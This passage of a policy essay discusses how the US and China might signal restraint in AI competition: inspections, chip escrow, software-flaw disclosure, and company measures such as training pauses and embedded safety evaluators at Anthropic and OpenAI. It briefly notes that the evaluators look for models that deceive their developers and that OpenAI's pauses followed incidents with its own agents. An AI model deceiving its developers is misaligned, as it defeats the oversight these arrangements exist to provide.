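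How much a government risks by admitting inspectors depends on who chooses where they go. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) recommend learning from the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. For AI, each country could let the other's engineers monitor one training run from start to finish. This would show whether the monitoring equipment worked but reveal little about intentions, because a cheating government would offer an innocent run. If the visitors could choose any large data centre at a day's notice, a cheating government would have to abandon its forbidden project or hide it somewhere smaller. Even an honest government would expose trade secrets, and perhaps military ones, in such inspections.

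Brundage and Werner also suggest that Washington pay to repair flaws in open-source software, the freely available code that much of the world's computing depends on. Paying for repairs would be a weak signal by itself, because a government that planned to cheat uses the same software and would want it fixed too. Reporting flaws that American spies had been saving would be a stronger one, because the spies would lose the chance to use them for hacking. Chinese engineers could read the repairs themselves, but they could not tell how many flaws the Americans had kept back, which limits what the gesture could prove.

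All of these signals mainly show restraint. The best evidence that a government is trying to enforce the rules is action against a firm or client it would rather protect. A government that was cheating by using the firm for a forbidden project would lose the project. The rival could see the firm's services stop and its engineers look for other jobs, although the government might have moved the best engineers to a secret laboratory.

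How convincing a concession is depends heavily on its target. In 2020 Beijing stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares in what would have been the largest listing ever. It did so for its own reasons, so Americans would learn little from seeing it punish another firm that had annoyed the leadership. Washington's suspension of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was hard on an American company, but it was meant to keep foreigners from using them. If Beijing told a Chinese developer not to publish its best model, Washington could not tell whether Beijing had shelved the model or kept it for the army. Beijing would be much more convincing if it closed a project that Washington had identified, at a company Beijing relied on.

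Giving up a chip advantage comes closest to Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks, because a government planning to break out of a freeze would need its chips. Washington could let China buy more chips, and Beijing would know it had received them. But the sales would earn American companies money and might keep China dependent on them, so a suspicious Chinese official could think that even an untrustworthy Washington would sell them.

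The United States could instead put some of its own chips out of use by placing them in a neutral country's custody. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a state hands over assets that it gets back if it keeps its promise and loses if it breaks it. They doubt that ordinary assets could be valuable enough, because a state that expected AI to make it dominant might consider any sum worth losing. A government's aims may also change once it has the power to dominate others. Depositing chips would reduce both problems, because without them the state would find it harder to become dominant, whoever was in office. American companies would object strongly, and China would have to deposit chips as well, or the United States would be giving away its lead.

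### Why a company's signal is not its government's

AI companies sent some of these signals themselves in 2026. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks that summer, and the Associated Press reported another pause in September. Both pauses followed incidents with OpenAI's own agents, so the company had reasons to stop that were unrelated to reassuring China.

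Companies also promised to admit outsiders. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which will publish its findings. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except customers' data, legal matters and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot forbid publication, but it can ask METR to remove information in a few predefined categories.

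Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had promised the same kind of access in September, but the programme OpenAI described on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. It admits four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, for limited projects. Transluce's staff will have six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, while Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that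 it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The signal's value depends on the restrictions. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. A company with something to hide could refuse to confirm an awkward fact. But Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, so hiding things would have consequences.

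Evaluators also need to be independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, appears not to meet this condition because it sells consulting services based on Claude.

OpenAI was also under pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued the company that week over its safety record, and that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord. As with Gorbachev's concessions during Soviet decline, an observer who thinks the company had little choice will learn less about its intentions. But the evaluators may find something dangerous regardless of why OpenAI let them in.

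China could learn little about the US government from even an excellent programme, because only the companies gave anything up. The government could still buy a model for the armed forces or encourage a competitor to continue while OpenAI paused. The accord is voluntary, and companies that signed it can change their policies. The evaluators' task is to find models that deceive their developers, not to check whether the United States is keeping a promise to China. Chinese officials also cannot question the evaluators in private or choose what they examine.

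CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in 2023 that AI companies' interests may differ from those of their home countries, but foreign observers don't always distinguish between the two. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers regarded the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American state power. Beijing could therefore treat an American company's new model as a threat from Washington, yet dismiss the same company's pause as a business decision. Americans might wrongly assume that the Chinese government had ordered whatever a Chinese laboratory did.

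Washington could turn the companies' pledges into a signal of its own by requiring every leading developer to admit evaluators, including for military work. Congress would have to pass the law over investors' objections, and the Pentagon would have to accept outsiders. A government hiding a forbidden project would try hard to avoid such scrutiny. Beijing would still want some say in choosing the evaluators. It could offer the same access to its own laboratories, and the two sides could then compare what each had refused to show.
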